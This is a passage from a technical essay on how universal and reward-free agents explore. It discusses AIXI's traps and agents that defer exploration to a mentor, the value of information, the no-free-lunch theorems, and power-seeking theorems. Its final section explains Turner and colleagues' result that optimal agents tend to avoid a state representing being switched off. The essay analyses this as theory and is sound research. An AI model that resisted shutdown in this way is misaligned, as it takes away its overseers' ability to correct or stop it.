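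The theorem is asymptotic, so it doesn't specify when the robot would be destroyed. It also depends on requiring success in every computable environment, however far-fetched. In an online discussion of the paper, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a commenter objected that we know the laws of physics won't change tomorrow, so we don't need to explore as if they might. Cohen replied that we are only fairly sure of this, and that even with more realistic kinds of uncertainty, an agent must either forgo some knowledge or risk destruction.

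The objection is a good reason to drop the guarantee. But a designer who drops it has to decide which possibilities the agent may neglect, usually by choosing a prior. If a universal agent is Bayes-optimal, its prior determines how much it explores, and a bad prior can stop it from exploring at all. If its exploration doesn't depend on having a good prior, it will sooner or later try whatever can destroy it. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to decide at some point that exploring further isn't worth the risk. In the online discussion, Cohen adds that a Bayes-optimal agent balances learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal one, but that nothing guarantees the right balance, since almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some universal prior.

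His preferred solution is to leave exploration to someone trustworthy. The 2020 paper describes an agent called Mentee that maximises expected reward but hands control to a mentor to explore, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and almost never hands over control. In a simple test world with permanent traps, it outperformed both a weak mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents.

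*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a later agent whose mentors explore for at most about *T*^(2/3) log *T* of the first *T* steps. Ignoring constants, that limit is 14% of the first million steps and 2% of the first billion. Such agents avoid the dilemma by giving up the claim to generality. Mentee is guaranteed only to match its mentor, who may never have tried the best action, and its safety depends on what the mentor already knows about the environment.

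### Whether a natural prior avoids the problem

Defenders of AIXI can reply that the dogmatic prior is contrived, and that an agent should start from a prior that favours simple worlds. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) build their extension of AIXI on such a prior in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, following Occam's razor. Leike and Hutter themselves say that the machines in their proofs should count as unnatural.

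This reply has a good argument behind it. On an ordinary machine, a program that punishes the robot for leaving the worse hatch has to specify the hatch and the punishment, so it is longer than one in which the hatches simply dispense tokens. A program that gives the robot endless tokens for leaving would be about as long as the one that punishes it. The threat of punishment therefore has little weight to begin with, and the equally simple promise of tokens largely offsets it. A dogmatic prior makes the threat powerful by giving it a very short program while leaving the promise's program long.

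"Natural" is hard to define. One proposal requires that the chosen machine and some reference machine can each run the other's programs with a short translator. As Leike and Hutter point out, this only moves the problem to the choice of the reference machine. The requirement may also fail to exclude dogmatism, because the translators for a dogmatic machine are short when the policy it enforces is simple. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to do without a reference machine. He imagined machines simulating one another at random, with shorter translators more likely, and looked for the long-run share of each machine, but found that no stable distribution exists.

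A definition that excluded only the extreme cases would still leave much of the agent's exploration undetermined. In the example with two buttons, the prior gave a probability of ½ to the second button never giving a reward. Suppose another designer raises this to 0.95 and divides the remaining 0.05 over the possible starting steps in the same proportions as before. A first press of the second button is then worth at most 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.45 = 0.4775 at any step, so the agent never presses it.

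Both priors cover the same environments, and neither contains a threat. The odds they give that the button ever yields reward differ by a factor of 19, or a little over 4 bits of program length. Only one of the two agents ever presses the button, and it does so early in its life.

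## Whether information can be ranked without knowing the reward

An agent that explores without a task still has to choose between observations, but the knowledge-seeking robot had no preference between the label and the plate. Statisticians and economists have long asked whether one observation can be better than another before anyone knows the reward, and they have proved theorems that answer the question fairly exactly.

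### Free information

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent never lowers its expected return by looking at free evidence before it acts. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024), Frank Ramsey anticipated the argument in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson did so in a 1931 paper.

The proof is short. An agent that looks can still take the action it would have taken without looking. Averaged over the possible results, the expected return of that action is the same as before. If some result makes another action better, the agent can switch. Therefore

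average over results of ( max over *a* of E[return of *a* | result] ) ≥ max over *a* of E[return of *a*]

This holds for every reward, which gives curiosity some support, but free information may still be useless. De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, prove that information is worth nothing exactly when some action that was best beforehand remains best after every possible result. In their example, the world is in one of two states, and an agent chooses among three actions. The first has a payoff of 3 in the first state and 0 in the second, the second has a payoff of 2 in both, and the third has a payoff of 0 in the first state and 2.5 in the second. The second action is best as long as the probability of the second state is between 1/3 and 4/5. If the agent initially puts that probability at 1/2, a signal that moves it to 0.4 or 0.6 has no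 value, although the information gain is about 0.03 bits. A signal that moves it to 0.1 or 0.9 raises the agent's expected payoff from 2 to 2.475.

Good's theorem has conditions that exploration often breaks. Looking must not itself reduce the agent's reward, and it must not change the facts on which the payoffs depend. The caterpillar loses some reward by looking at the bush, and a robot that tests a key may jam the lock. The agent must also have a single probability distribution, update it by Bayes' rule and maximise expected return.

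That last condition matters to anyone who hopes to avoid priors. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that Good's theorem doesn't carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs, such as a range of probabilities, under the plausible decision rules for them. Suppose a robot can take 0.4 tokens for certain or bet that a fair coin landed heads, which pays 1 token if it did. The robot judges each option by its lowest expected payoff, so it takes the bet, which is worth 0.5. Then someone offers to tell it whether the coin landed the same way up as a switch on the wall, and the robot has no idea how likely the switch is to be up. After either answer, the probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, so the bet's lowest expected payoff is 0 and the robot takes the 0.4. By its own standard, the free answer has made it worse off, since it would have had a bet worth 0.5 without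 it.

A cautious agent may also have no use for extra information. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2026) describes a health agency that knows how a cough and a fever each relate to two diseases, but not how the two symptoms relate to each other. Its treatment gains 30 for patients with one disease and loses 20 for patients with the other. Treating everyone who coughs guarantees an average of 8.5, and no rule that also uses the fever can guarantee more. If the agency knew that the symptoms were independent given the disease, using both would yield 8.75.

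### When one source is better for every task

Good compared looking with not looking. In the early 1950s David Blackwell compared two things to look at. He described an experiment by the probability of each signal in each possible state of the world. Experiment *Q* is a garbling of experiment *P* if someone who sees only *P*'s signal *y* can produce *Q*'s signal *z* by adding noise *g*:

*Q*(*z* | state) = Σ over *y* of *g*(*z* | *y*) · *P*(*y* | state)

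The noise must not depend on the state. Suppose dust on the label makes the robot misread its colour one time in five. The dusty reading is a garbling of the clean one, because a robot with the clean reading could imitate it by reporting the wrong colour one time in five.

By Blackwell's theorem, *P* is at least as good as *Q* for every decision problem exactly when *Q* is a garbling of *P*. If *Q* is a garbling of *P*, an agent with *P* can generate *Q*'s signal for itself and then do whatever it would have done with *Q*. More surprisingly, if *Q* is not a garbling of *P*, then *Q* is better for some set of actions and payoffs. The proof uses the fact that the experiments an agent could produce by garbling *P* form a convex set. If *Q* lies outside this set, a flat surface separates the two, and the coefficients of that surface serve as the payoffs of a task in which *Q* is better.

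Blackwell's ordering therefore partly supports the case for curiosity, because some observations are better than others whatever the reward, and an agent can know this without a prior over tasks.

### Reading one of two bits

The ordering leaves many other pairs unranked. Suppose an agent can read only one of two independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, such as the answers on the label and the plate in the closed room. It later earns 1 for correctly naming a particular bit. It earns 1 if it read that bit and ½ on average if it read the other, so each reading is best for one of the two rewards.

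Neither reading is a garbling of the other, because the two bits are independent and adding noise to a reading of one can't make it depend on the other. Reading both bits is better than reading either one, and reading either one is at least as good as reading nothing. But no ranking of the two single readings holds for every reward, so the reward-free ranking is only partial.

This differs from a tie, because making one of two equally good readings slightly worse would settle the choice. Suppose dust makes the plate right only 90% of the time, while the label stays clean. The expected information gain is now 1 bit for the label and 0.53 bits for the plate. But if the owner wants heat with probability 0.8, reading the plate succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × ½ = 0.82, and reading the label with probability 0.6. Blackwell's ordering doesn't support preferring the label because it offers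 more bits.

Economists have proposed looser orderings that rank more pairs. *Weighted Garbling* (Kim and Obara, 2026) ranks one experiment above another if the first is guaranteed at least some fixed fraction of the second's value in every decision problem. Blackwell's ordering doesn't rank a label that is right 80% of the time against one that is illegible half the time and otherwise right 90% of the time. The first label is better for naming the key, but only the second can help a robot that should act only when it is at least 85% sure. Applied to these labels, the paper's method guarantees the second two-thirds of the first's value. It guarantees the first no fraction of the second's value, so the second ranks higher.

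In *Prior-Free Blackwell*, Rosenthal (2025) considers a decision maker who sees the whole distribution of signals, as if the experiment were repeated endlessly, and judges each action by its worst case. For this decision maker, one experiment is at least as good as another if the signal frequencies of the first determine those of the second.

Neither proposal ranks the two single bits. Reading the label is worth nothing to a robot that has to turn the valve, so it doesn't guarantee any positive fraction of the value of reading the plate. However many rooms the robot visits, it can't infer the share of plates marked "left" from the share of labels marked "red".

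### The reward behind a measure of information

Information gain gives every observation a number, so it ranks all pairs, including those that Blackwell's ordering does not rank. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, call a measure of information valid if it equals the value of news in some decision problem, and they characterise all valid measures. Entropy-based information gain is one of them, and its decision problem is a forecasting task.

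Suppose the robot has to announce a probability *r*(ω) for every possible state ω of the room, and then earns log₂ *r*(ω) for the true state. A certain and correct forecast earns 0, and any other earns less. If the robot's beliefs are *p*, its expected payoff is

Σ *p*(ω) log₂ *r*(ω)

This is highest when the robot announces its actual beliefs, so that *r* = *p*, and the sum is then −Ent(*p*), the negative of the entropy. The value of an observation is the expected rise in this payoff:

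Ent(prior) − E[ Ent(posterior) ]

That is the expected information gain, which was 1 bit for each notice in the room.

An agent that seeks information gain therefore acts as if its task will be to predict the complete state of its environment under a logarithmic payoff. Other tasks give different, equally valid measures of information.

| What the robot will have to do | Value of reading the label | Value of reading the plate |
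|---|---|---|
| Forecast the whole room, with the log payoff | 1 | 1 |
| Forecast it with weights of 0.8 for the key and 0.2 for the valve | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Name the right key | 0.5 | 0 |
| Name the right valve direction | 0 | 0.5 |

The task in the top row treats all bits alike, so it can value one fact more than another. A defender of information gain therefore can't call it neutral on the grounds that it treats all facts alike. If someone has stamped a random serial number of twenty binary digits inside the radiator, reading that number is worth twenty times as much as reading the label. A designer who finds this absurd has a different task in mind.

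### Comparing whole policies

An exploring agent makes a long series of observations, and its early actions affect which ones it can make later. In an October 2026 preprint, Viteri and colleagues extend Blackwell's comparison from single experiments to policies.

In their framework, a world specifies how the environment would respond to any sequence of actions. Running a policy for some number of steps produces a history of actions and observations, which plays the part of the signal. To compare policy π with policy ρ, they measure how well a decoder, a procedure that may add randomness but doesn't know which world it is in, can turn π's history into an artificial history of ρ's first *n* steps. The error is

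min over decoders of max over worlds of *d*(artificial history, real history)

where *d* is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Policy π explores at least as well as ρ if, for every *n*, the error shrinks to zero as π runs for longer. If the reverse doesn't hold, π strictly dominates ρ.

The definition involves neither a reward nor a prior. For any prior and any later payoffs between 0 and 1, an agent that uses the artificial history in place of the real one lowers its expected payoff by at most the error.

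In the alarm machine from the opening section, inspecting strictly dominates playing by this definition. An inspecting agent still hears the alarm, and it can make up the digits and colours. An agent that skips the inspection can't reproduce its answer, because however long the alarm has been silent, it may still ring. A policy that inspects with probability *s* reproduces the inspection with a permanent error of (1 − *s*)/2.

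The comparison covers only evidence, but a reward may depend on other things. An agent that waits a million steps before reading a notice ranks equal to one that reads it at once. Inspecting also leaves an agent with a permanently dark display, so the agent fails if its owner later wants the display lit, however much it knows. Dominance therefore implies evidence that is at least as useful for any later decision, but it doesn't imply a higher return.

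### Which curious agents choose worse evidence

Viteri and colleagues then calculate which policies maximise various intrinsic rewards. They assume exact optimisation, so the failures come from the rewards rather than from imperfect learning. In each environment, one option at the start reveals something that the agent can't fully learn any other way.

| Intrinsic reward | Environment | Probability of taking the revealing option | Lasting error |
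|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise, in two versions | Alarm, discounted | 0 | 1/2 |
| Visit counts | Alarm, total over 64 steps or more | 0 | 1/2 |
| Empowerment | Alarm, discounted or long-run average | 0 | 1/2 |
| Even spread over states | Three states, discounted | 0 | 1/2 |
| Distinguishable skills and varied actions | Five states | 0 to 1/2 | 1/4 to 1/2 |
| Varied actions and outcomes | Five states, discounted | 1/3 | 1/3 |
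| Information gain | Alarm, discounted | 1 | 0 |
| Information gain | Alarm, undiscounted total over all time | Anything from 0 to 1 | 0 to 1/2 |

The surprise-seeker goes wrong because of the display's colours. Both modes offer an expected surprise of 2 bits at startup, but a live display then adds 1 bit at every second step, because its colour is set by a coin toss, while a dark display adds nothing. Empowerment also favours the live display, which responds to the buttons. The agent designed to spread its time evenly over states favours the uninformative action. In its environment, that action gives a more even spread because it leads to one of two states at random, while the revealing action always leads to the same state.

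Each failure occurs in an environment built to produce it. The failures show that these rewards don't pick the better evidence in every environment, but not how often the rewards fail in ordinary ones. The sizes of the errors also aren't comparable across environments.

Two other rewards measure how much the agent's beliefs change. The absolute reward is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of all the worlds, and the Hellinger reward is the sum of the squared changes in the square roots of those probabilities. Both lead the agent to inspect the alarm machine. Both fail in a second environment with four unknown bits, where the agent can either see all four at once or see three one after another and never learn the fourth. The table gives the undiscounted totals. The Brier reward is the sum of the squared changes in the probabilities.

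| Reward | Four bits at once | Three bits in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute | 1.88 | 3 |

Frankel and Kamenica explain this by proving that, under a valid measure, the expected information equals the expected fall in a matching measure of uncertainty. The total over a series of observations then depends only on the uncertainty at the start and at the end, so splitting the information into parts does not increase the total. The absolute and Hellinger rewards violate this, so neither is the value of information in any decision problem. Frankel and Kamenica also show that valid measures are the only payment schemes that never give anyone a reason to delay revealing information.

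Viteri and colleagues have a weaker result for compression progress, a reward for finding a shorter description of past observations. They consider a machine with two buttons, where one reveals an unknown bit and the other returns a coin toss. If the designer fixes the description language before anyone decides which button is which, then for one of the two arrangements some optimal policy starts with the useless coin-toss button. The result doesn't apply if the compressor knows the arrangement.

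### Information gain without a deadline

The last row of the first table looks odd because information gain leads the agent to inspect under every discount factor below 1 but leaves it indifferent without discounting. The prior explains this. Viteri and colleagues give a probability of ½ to an alarm that never rings, ¼ to one that first rings at the first opportunity, ⅛ to one that first rings at the second, and so on. This distribution has an entropy of 2 bits, and every policy gains all 2 bits over unlimited time. An agent that skips the inspection approaches that total just by listening. After ten silent opportunities, it gives a probability of only about one in a thousand to the alarm ever ringing.

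A Bayesian could therefore reply that skipping the inspection loses nothing in the end. The error of ½ remains only because the decoder has to work in every world, including those where the alarm first rings after a million silent opportunities. Viteri and colleagues also define a version of their ordering that averages the error over worlds using the prior, and by their theorem about that version, the two startup modes rank equally. So even a comparison of evidence that involves no reward depends on whether one judges by the average or the worst case.

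This disagreement disappears when there are finitely many possible worlds. If the least likely world has probability *a*, an average error of ε means an error of at most ε/*a* in any world. For example, with four equally likely worlds, an average error of 1% means an error of at most 4% in any one of them.

This is the basis of their positive theorem. It assumes finitely many worlds, actions and observations, and a prior that gives every world some probability. Let Ψ be any continuous, strictly convex function of the agent's beliefs, and let the agent's total reward be

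limit of E[ Ψ(posterior) ] − Ψ(prior)

Then a policy that strictly dominates another has a strictly higher total. If some policy dominates or equals all the others, the policies with the highest total are exactly those that explore completely in this sense. Information gain is the case where Ψ is negative entropy, and the Brier reward is the case where Ψ is the sum of squared probabilities.

Strict convexity means that every change in belief is worth something on average. The forecasting task has this property because any change in the robot's beliefs changes its best forecast, but the task of naming the key lacks it because nothing on the plate affects the answer. The theorem is the best argument that a drive without an outside reward can be coherent. In a finite class of worlds, an agent that seeks information gain never chooses evidence that is worse for every purpose. But infinitely many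 functions Ψ satisfy the theorem, and they are only guaranteed to rank two policies the same way when one dominates the other.

### A score for any class of worlds

For infinite classes, Viteri and colleagues construct a score directly from the errors. They list countably many test experiments that between them approximate everything an agent could do in a finite number of steps. If *ℓⱼ*(π) is the error that remains when π's history has to reproduce test *j*, the score is

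*J*(π) = 1 − Σ *wⱼ ℓⱼ*(π)

The weights *wⱼ* are positive and add up to 1. For any class of worlds, a policy that strictly dominates another has a higher score. This holds for any positive weights, so the theorem does not determine which to choose. Viteri and colleagues describe the weights as setting priorities among the tests.

No algorithm can calculate such a score for every policy. A robot could run a computer program and read the label only when the program stops. This policy ranks equal to reading the label at once if the program ever stops, and equal to never reading it otherwise. An algorithm that calculated the score accurately enough could therefore determine whether the program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs. The argument applies to any score that respects the ordering and ranks reading above never reading, including undiscounted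 information gain. Discounting removes this obstacle by making the distant future negligible, but a discounted score ranks early reading above late reading, while the ordering treats them as equal.

The errors can be computed for short runs. Viteri and colleagues tested 22 classes of four or eight small worlds, each with two actions and two observations. One policy acted for three steps and minimised its average error over all 128 three-step plans. They then measured its largest error over 32,768 four-step plans that it hadn't trained for. This error was smaller than that of the policy with the highest Brier reward in 18 classes, equal in two and larger in two.

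Other comparisons were less favourable. A policy that minimised the largest three-step error, while earning at least as much Brier reward as the average-error policy, beat it in 15 classes and lost in six. In another test, policies had to reproduce the histories of six fixed policies to within 2%. With four steps, the Brier policy did so in six classes, and the policies minimising the average and the largest error did so in four each. With five steps, the Brier policy succeeded in ten classes, the average-error policy in 14 and the largest-error policy in 16. In an earlier benchmark of ten classes, a policy built on simulation error tied with the Brier policy five times and lost five times, failing a standard that Viteri and colleagues had set in advance. They also designed the comparisons on the 22 classes after looking at the cases, so these results illustrate trade-offs and don't establish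 that either approach is better.

AI assistants contributed to the proofs and experiments. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified the accompanying formal versions, but this doesn't guarantee that each formula matches the published reward it represents.

In 21 of the 22 pairs matched for Brier reward, neither policy's history could reproduce the other's. The policies in each pair had different objectives, so some pairs were likely to be incomparable. Still, the ordering could rank almost none of the choices these agents faced.

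### Choices that can't be undone

Viteri and colleagues prove that an agent in the two-bit example can't escape the problem by choosing at random or collecting more evidence later if its choice is irreversible. In their version, the agent may randomise, remember everything and continue for as long as it likes, but its first action reveals one of the bits and every later observation is zero.

If a policy reads the first bit with probability *s*, its lasting errors are

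(1 − *s*)/2 for the first bit and *s*/2 for the second

Raising *s* lowers one error and raises the other by the same amount, so no policy dominates another with a different *s*, and none explores completely. Every policy has at least one error of ¼ or more. The proof does not use a prior over tasks.

This problem depends on the agent being unable to go back for the other bit. If it could go back, it would eventually read both, and its history would contain the result of either reading. The partial ranking would then not matter, because one policy would be at least as good as all the others. Reward-free exploration assumes this situation when it lets the agent restart after every episode. In the closed room, the robot has time to read only one notice, so every policy that reads a notice is undominated.

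A designer who refuses to assign probabilities to the owner's requests can still choose the policy with the best worst case. A robot that tosses a coin to decide which notice to read has a 0.75 chance of success on either request, and no policy guarantees more. If the owner wants the box with probability 0.8, the coin toss still succeeds with probability 0.75, but another policy would succeed with probability 0.9.

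The designer could also use the score. Suppose nearly all the weight falls on two tests, reading the label and reading the plate. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the policy with the highest score reads the label, and with the weights reversed, it reads the plate. The robot made the same choices when 0.8 and 0.2 were the probabilities of the owner's requests.

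## What follows from averaging over all reward functions

A designer who can't say which rewards are likely may decide to treat all reward functions alike. Some people conclude from this that no way of exploring is better than any other. Others draw the opposite conclusion, that most reward functions favour the same intermediate goals, such as keeping options open or gathering information. Each conclusion has a theorem behind it, but people often read more into these theorems than they prove.

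### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known result of this kind in 1997. It concerns search. An unknown function *f* gives a value to each of a finite set of points, and an algorithm looks at one point after another, choosing each on the basis of the values it has already seen. It may not look at the same point twice. After *m* looks, a score Φ rates the list of values found, for instance by the highest value in it. The theorem states that the total

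Σ over *f* of E[ Φ | *f*, *m*, algorithm ]

is the same for every algorithm, whatever the score.

The proof is short when there are only three points, *a*, *b* and *c*, and each has the value 0 or 1. There are then eight possible functions and eight possible lists of observed values. Suppose an algorithm produces the list 0, 1, 1. It always starts at the same point, say *a*, so *f*(*a*) = 0. After seeing a 0 it always goes to the same second point, say *c*, so *f*(*c*) = 1, which leaves *f*(*b*) = 1. Only one function therefore produces this list, and the same reasoning applies to any other list and any other algorithm. Every algorithm thus produces each list exactly once across the eight functions, so any score calculated from the list has the same total for every algorithm.

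The table shows this for two algorithms. One looks at *a*, *b* and *c* in order. The other starts at *c*, then goes to *a* if it finds a 1 or to *b* if it finds a 0.

| Values at *a*, *b*, *c* | List found in the order *a*, *b*, *c* | List found when starting at *c* |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
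| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Both algorithms find a 1 within two looks for six of the eight functions, though not for the same six.

The eight functions don't all have to be equally likely for every algorithm to perform equally well on average. It is necessary and sufficient that functions with the same values in a different arrangement have the same probability. Christian Igel and Marc Toussaint proved this in 2004, and *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) states the condition. The three functions with a single 1 must therefore be equally likely, and so must the three with a single 0, but the two constant functions can have any probability. Suppose instead that there is always a single 1, which is at *c* with probability ½ and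 at *a* or *b* with probability ¼ each. An algorithm that starts at *c* then finds it on the first try half the time, and one that starts at *a* only a quarter of the time.

Most practical problems break the condition, because nearby points tend to have similar values. Wolpert doesn't dispute this, and *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) presents the uniform distribution as a tool for comparing algorithms, not as a belief about the world. An algorithm's expected score is the sum of its scores on each function, weighted by the probability of that function. If it beats random search on some functions, it must lose as much in total on the others, so anyone who recommends it is relying on the functions where it wins being more likely. Pointing out that real problems are not uniformly distributed doesn't help unless one can also say which functions are more likely.

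### Where to look and whether to look

The theorem compares algorithms only by their lists of newly visited points. Wolpert deliberately leaves out revisits because they would let an algorithm earn credit for going back to a good point it already knew. But an agent that collects a reward at every step earns much of its return that way. The theorem implies that every unvisited point is an equally good place to look, but not that looking is worthless.

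Suppose there are several closed boxes, each containing a prize whose value is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. On each turn, an agent picks a box and receives a reward equal to its prize. The prize stays in the box, so the agent can pick any opened box again. Now suppose the best prize so far is *x*, one box is still closed, and *n* turns are left.

If the agent stays with the best box, it collects *nx*. If it tries the closed box, it expects ½ on that turn and then takes the better of the two boxes on the remaining *n* − 1 turns. The larger of *x* and a uniform prize averages (1 + *x*²)/2, so trying is better when

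½ + (*n* − 1)(1 + *x*²)/2 > *nx*

which simplifies to *x* < √*n*/(1 + √*n*). With two turns left, the agent should try the closed box if *x* is below 0.586. With ten turns left the threshold is 0.760, and with a hundred it is 0.909. A discount factor of 0.9 and an endless future also give 0.760, which is then the Gittins index of a closed box.

The same thresholds apply if many boxes are still closed. They fall as turns run out, and the best prize so far never gets worse, so once the agent has a reason to stop opening boxes, it never has a reason to resume.

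Permuting the boxes doesn't change this prior, so the no-free-lunch theorem applies, and which closed box the agent opens doesn't matter, although how many it opens makes a large difference. Averaged over every possible assignment of prizes, an agent with ten turns earns 5 if it opens one box and stays with it, or if it opens a new box every turn. It earns 6.8 if it opens four boxes and then takes the best of them for the remaining six turns.

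Now suppose the agent knows that all the boxes contain the same prize, but not how large it is. Permuting the boxes still changes nothing, so the theorem still applies, but opening a second box is now useless. The theorem's condition can therefore hold whether looking is worth a lot or nothing. To tell which, the agent has to calculate the value of information using the prior over prizes, and treating all boxes alike determines only part of that prior.

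### Giving simple problems more weight

If all functions are equally likely, the values an agent has seen carry no information about the rest. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) point out the odd consequence that, after a thousand years of blue skies, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one. They replace the uniform distribution with one that favours functions with short programs, the kind of prior AIXI uses. They regard this bias as universal because it favours structure over randomness without favouring any particular kind of structure.

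Lattimore and Hutter's results concern classification, where a learner sees the correct labels of some items and must guess the rest. They prove that under the simplicity prior, some method guesses better than chance when there are enough items, so the no-free-lunch theorem fails. The method in the proof does little more than predict 1 for the remaining items if every label so far has been 1. They call this result extremely weak.

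They get a stronger one for a learner that picks the simplest function consistent with the labels it has seen. If the true function takes *K* bits to describe and the learner sees a small share θ of *n* items, then its share of wrong guesses is at most roughly

2*K*/(*n*θ)

If the function takes 100 bits to describe and the learner sees 100,000 of a million items, that comes to 0.2%, ignoring some constants. No computer can find the simplest function exactly, but compression programs can approximate it.

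The bound also requires well-chosen examples. Suppose the items are the sixteen four-digit binary strings and the correct label is the first digit. If the learner sees labels only for the eight strings that begin with 0, the simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which gets the other eight wrong. If a coin toss decides which labels it sees, it will probably find the right rule. Lattimore and Hutter doubt that even the best method would do well with bad examples under the simplicity prior. An exploring agent chooses its own examples, so it still has to decide where to look even if it prefers simple hypotheses.

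Everitt and colleagues studied search under the same kind of prior and first showed that some algorithms do have an advantage. A program of fixed length can describe a function that is 1 at the first point and 0 everywhere else. If the 1 is instead at a point with no shorter description than its position in the list, the program needs about 20 bits to locate it among a million points. The two functions have the same values in a different order, but the prior gives them very different probabilities, so the condition for the no-free-lunch theorem fails.

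The advantage turns out to be limited, and the same functions are responsible. The point with the 1 is like a needle in a haystack, because every look that finds a 0 reveals only that the needle is somewhere else. If all positions are equally likely, any algorithm needs (*N* + 1)/2 looks on average to find the needle among *N* points. These functions are also simple, since a program only has to state that there is a needle and where it is. The universal prior therefore gives each of them at least a fixed fraction *c* of the probability it would have if needles were the only possibility, and *c* doesn't depend on *N*. For any algorithm, computable or not,

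expected number of looks to find the maximum ≥ *c*(*N* + 1)/2

If *c* were 0.01, every algorithm would need at least 5,000 looks on average for a million points, and 5 million for a billion. The best algorithm can beat random search by at most a constant factor, however large the space is.

Everitt and colleagues caution that the constant is probably very small, so one algorithm may still be far faster than another on spaces of realistic size. But the result shows a difference between predicting and exploring. No limit comparable to the one on Solomonoff's prediction errors holds for finding the best of *N* points, because a function can be simple to describe and still hard to search.

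### Guarantees relative to a class

The simplicity prior replaces the uniform distribution over problems with a different one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, question whether anyone needs such a distribution. They argue that adopting a uniform one amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, and that Wolpert needs to justify doing so. They also find it unclear what a probability distribution over all learning problems would mean. If it expresses someone's beliefs, it needs a justification, and if it describes a physical chance process that generates problems, nobody has explained what that process is.

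There is still no universal method if we drop the distribution. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, proves versions of the result that don't assign probabilities to problems. In one, a method has to predict each bit of an infinite sequence. Any method eventually stops making mistakes on only countably many sequences, and never stops on uncountably many. One sequence on which it never stops is the one where every bit is the opposite of the method's prediction.

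Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that no rule for drawing conclusions from data works everywhere. They reply that many standard methods need both data and a class of candidate hypotheses that the user supplies. Such a method can be good in the sense that it makes the best use of whatever class it is given.

Their main example is the method of choosing the rule that makes the fewest errors on the examples so far. If the class *F* contains finitely many rules and the learner sees *n* examples drawn at random, then

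expected error of the chosen rule − error of the best rule in *F* ≤ √( ln |*F*| / (2*n*) )

With 1,000 rules and 1,000 examples, the right-hand side is 0.059, so on average the chosen rule is wrong at most 5.9 percentage points more often than the best rule in the class. This holds for any process that generates the examples and doesn't require assigning probabilities to the rules. A learner that chooses the rule with the most errors ends up close to the worst rule in the class.

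This guarantee is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorem, which gives both learners the same average performance. When labels are completely random, every rule in a small class is wrong about half the time on a large set of items. The careful learner, which gets close to the best rule, therefore does hardly any better than the perverse one, which gets close to the worst. The guarantee still holds, but it is useful only if the class contains a good rule.

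Wolpert also objects that guarantees of this kind fix the true function and average over the data the learner might have seen, whereas the learner's actual data are known and the function is uncertain. Most of them also count errors on all items, including those already seen. Using such a guarantee to calculate expected performance on unseen items, given the actual data, requires a distribution over functions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that counting errors on all items and counting them only on unseen items often give nearly the same result in practice. That answers the second complaint better than the first, which is part of the old dispute between Bayesian statisticians and their opponents.

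Reward-free exploration has the same kind of justification, relative to a given list of states. But the bound above assumes that examples are drawn at random. An exploring agent affects what it sees, so Jin and colleagues also needed their coverage guarantee.

Such guarantees are uninformative when data are scarce. With 1,000 rules and three examples, the bound exceeds 1, so it excludes nothing. The robot that has time to read only one notice has the same problem. Someone also has to choose the class, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that this choice needs its own justification, which will involve further assumptions. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) likewise concludes that methods can be justified relative to a model, but that no model has an absolute justification.

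### Whether most rewards favour keeping options open

The no-free-lunch theorem implies that if all arrangements of values are treated alike, no unvisited point is a better choice than another. Turner and colleagues treat rewards in much the same way, yet they find that some actions are better than others for most reward functions. The results differ because their agent knows the rewards and the environment before it acts.

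Suppose one action leads to a dead end, and another leads to a room where the agent can stay at either of two places. If a reward function makes the dead end strictly better than both places, swapping the rewards of the dead end and the first place makes the room better. This pairs each reward function under which the dead end is best with one under which the room is better, and leaves unpaired the functions under which the second place is best. Turner and colleagues prove this in general for finite MDPs. If the possibilities one action opens include a copy of those another opens, with different states in the same roles, and the two sets are suitably separate, then the first action is optimal for at least as many permutations of any reward function as the second.

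A second theorem covers agents that maximise average reward over the long run. When one set of states or cycles contains a copy of a smaller set, these agents tend to end up in the larger one. It follows that, for most permutations of a reward function, an agent that can settle in at least three places avoids any given one of them. If one of those places represents being switched off, the agent usually avoids it.

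Turner and colleagues also define a state's power as the average, over a distribution of rewards, of how well an optimal agent can do from there:

power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[ *V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*) ]

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the highest return available from state *s*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for already being in *s*, because the agent cannot control it. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the dead end has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two uniform draws.

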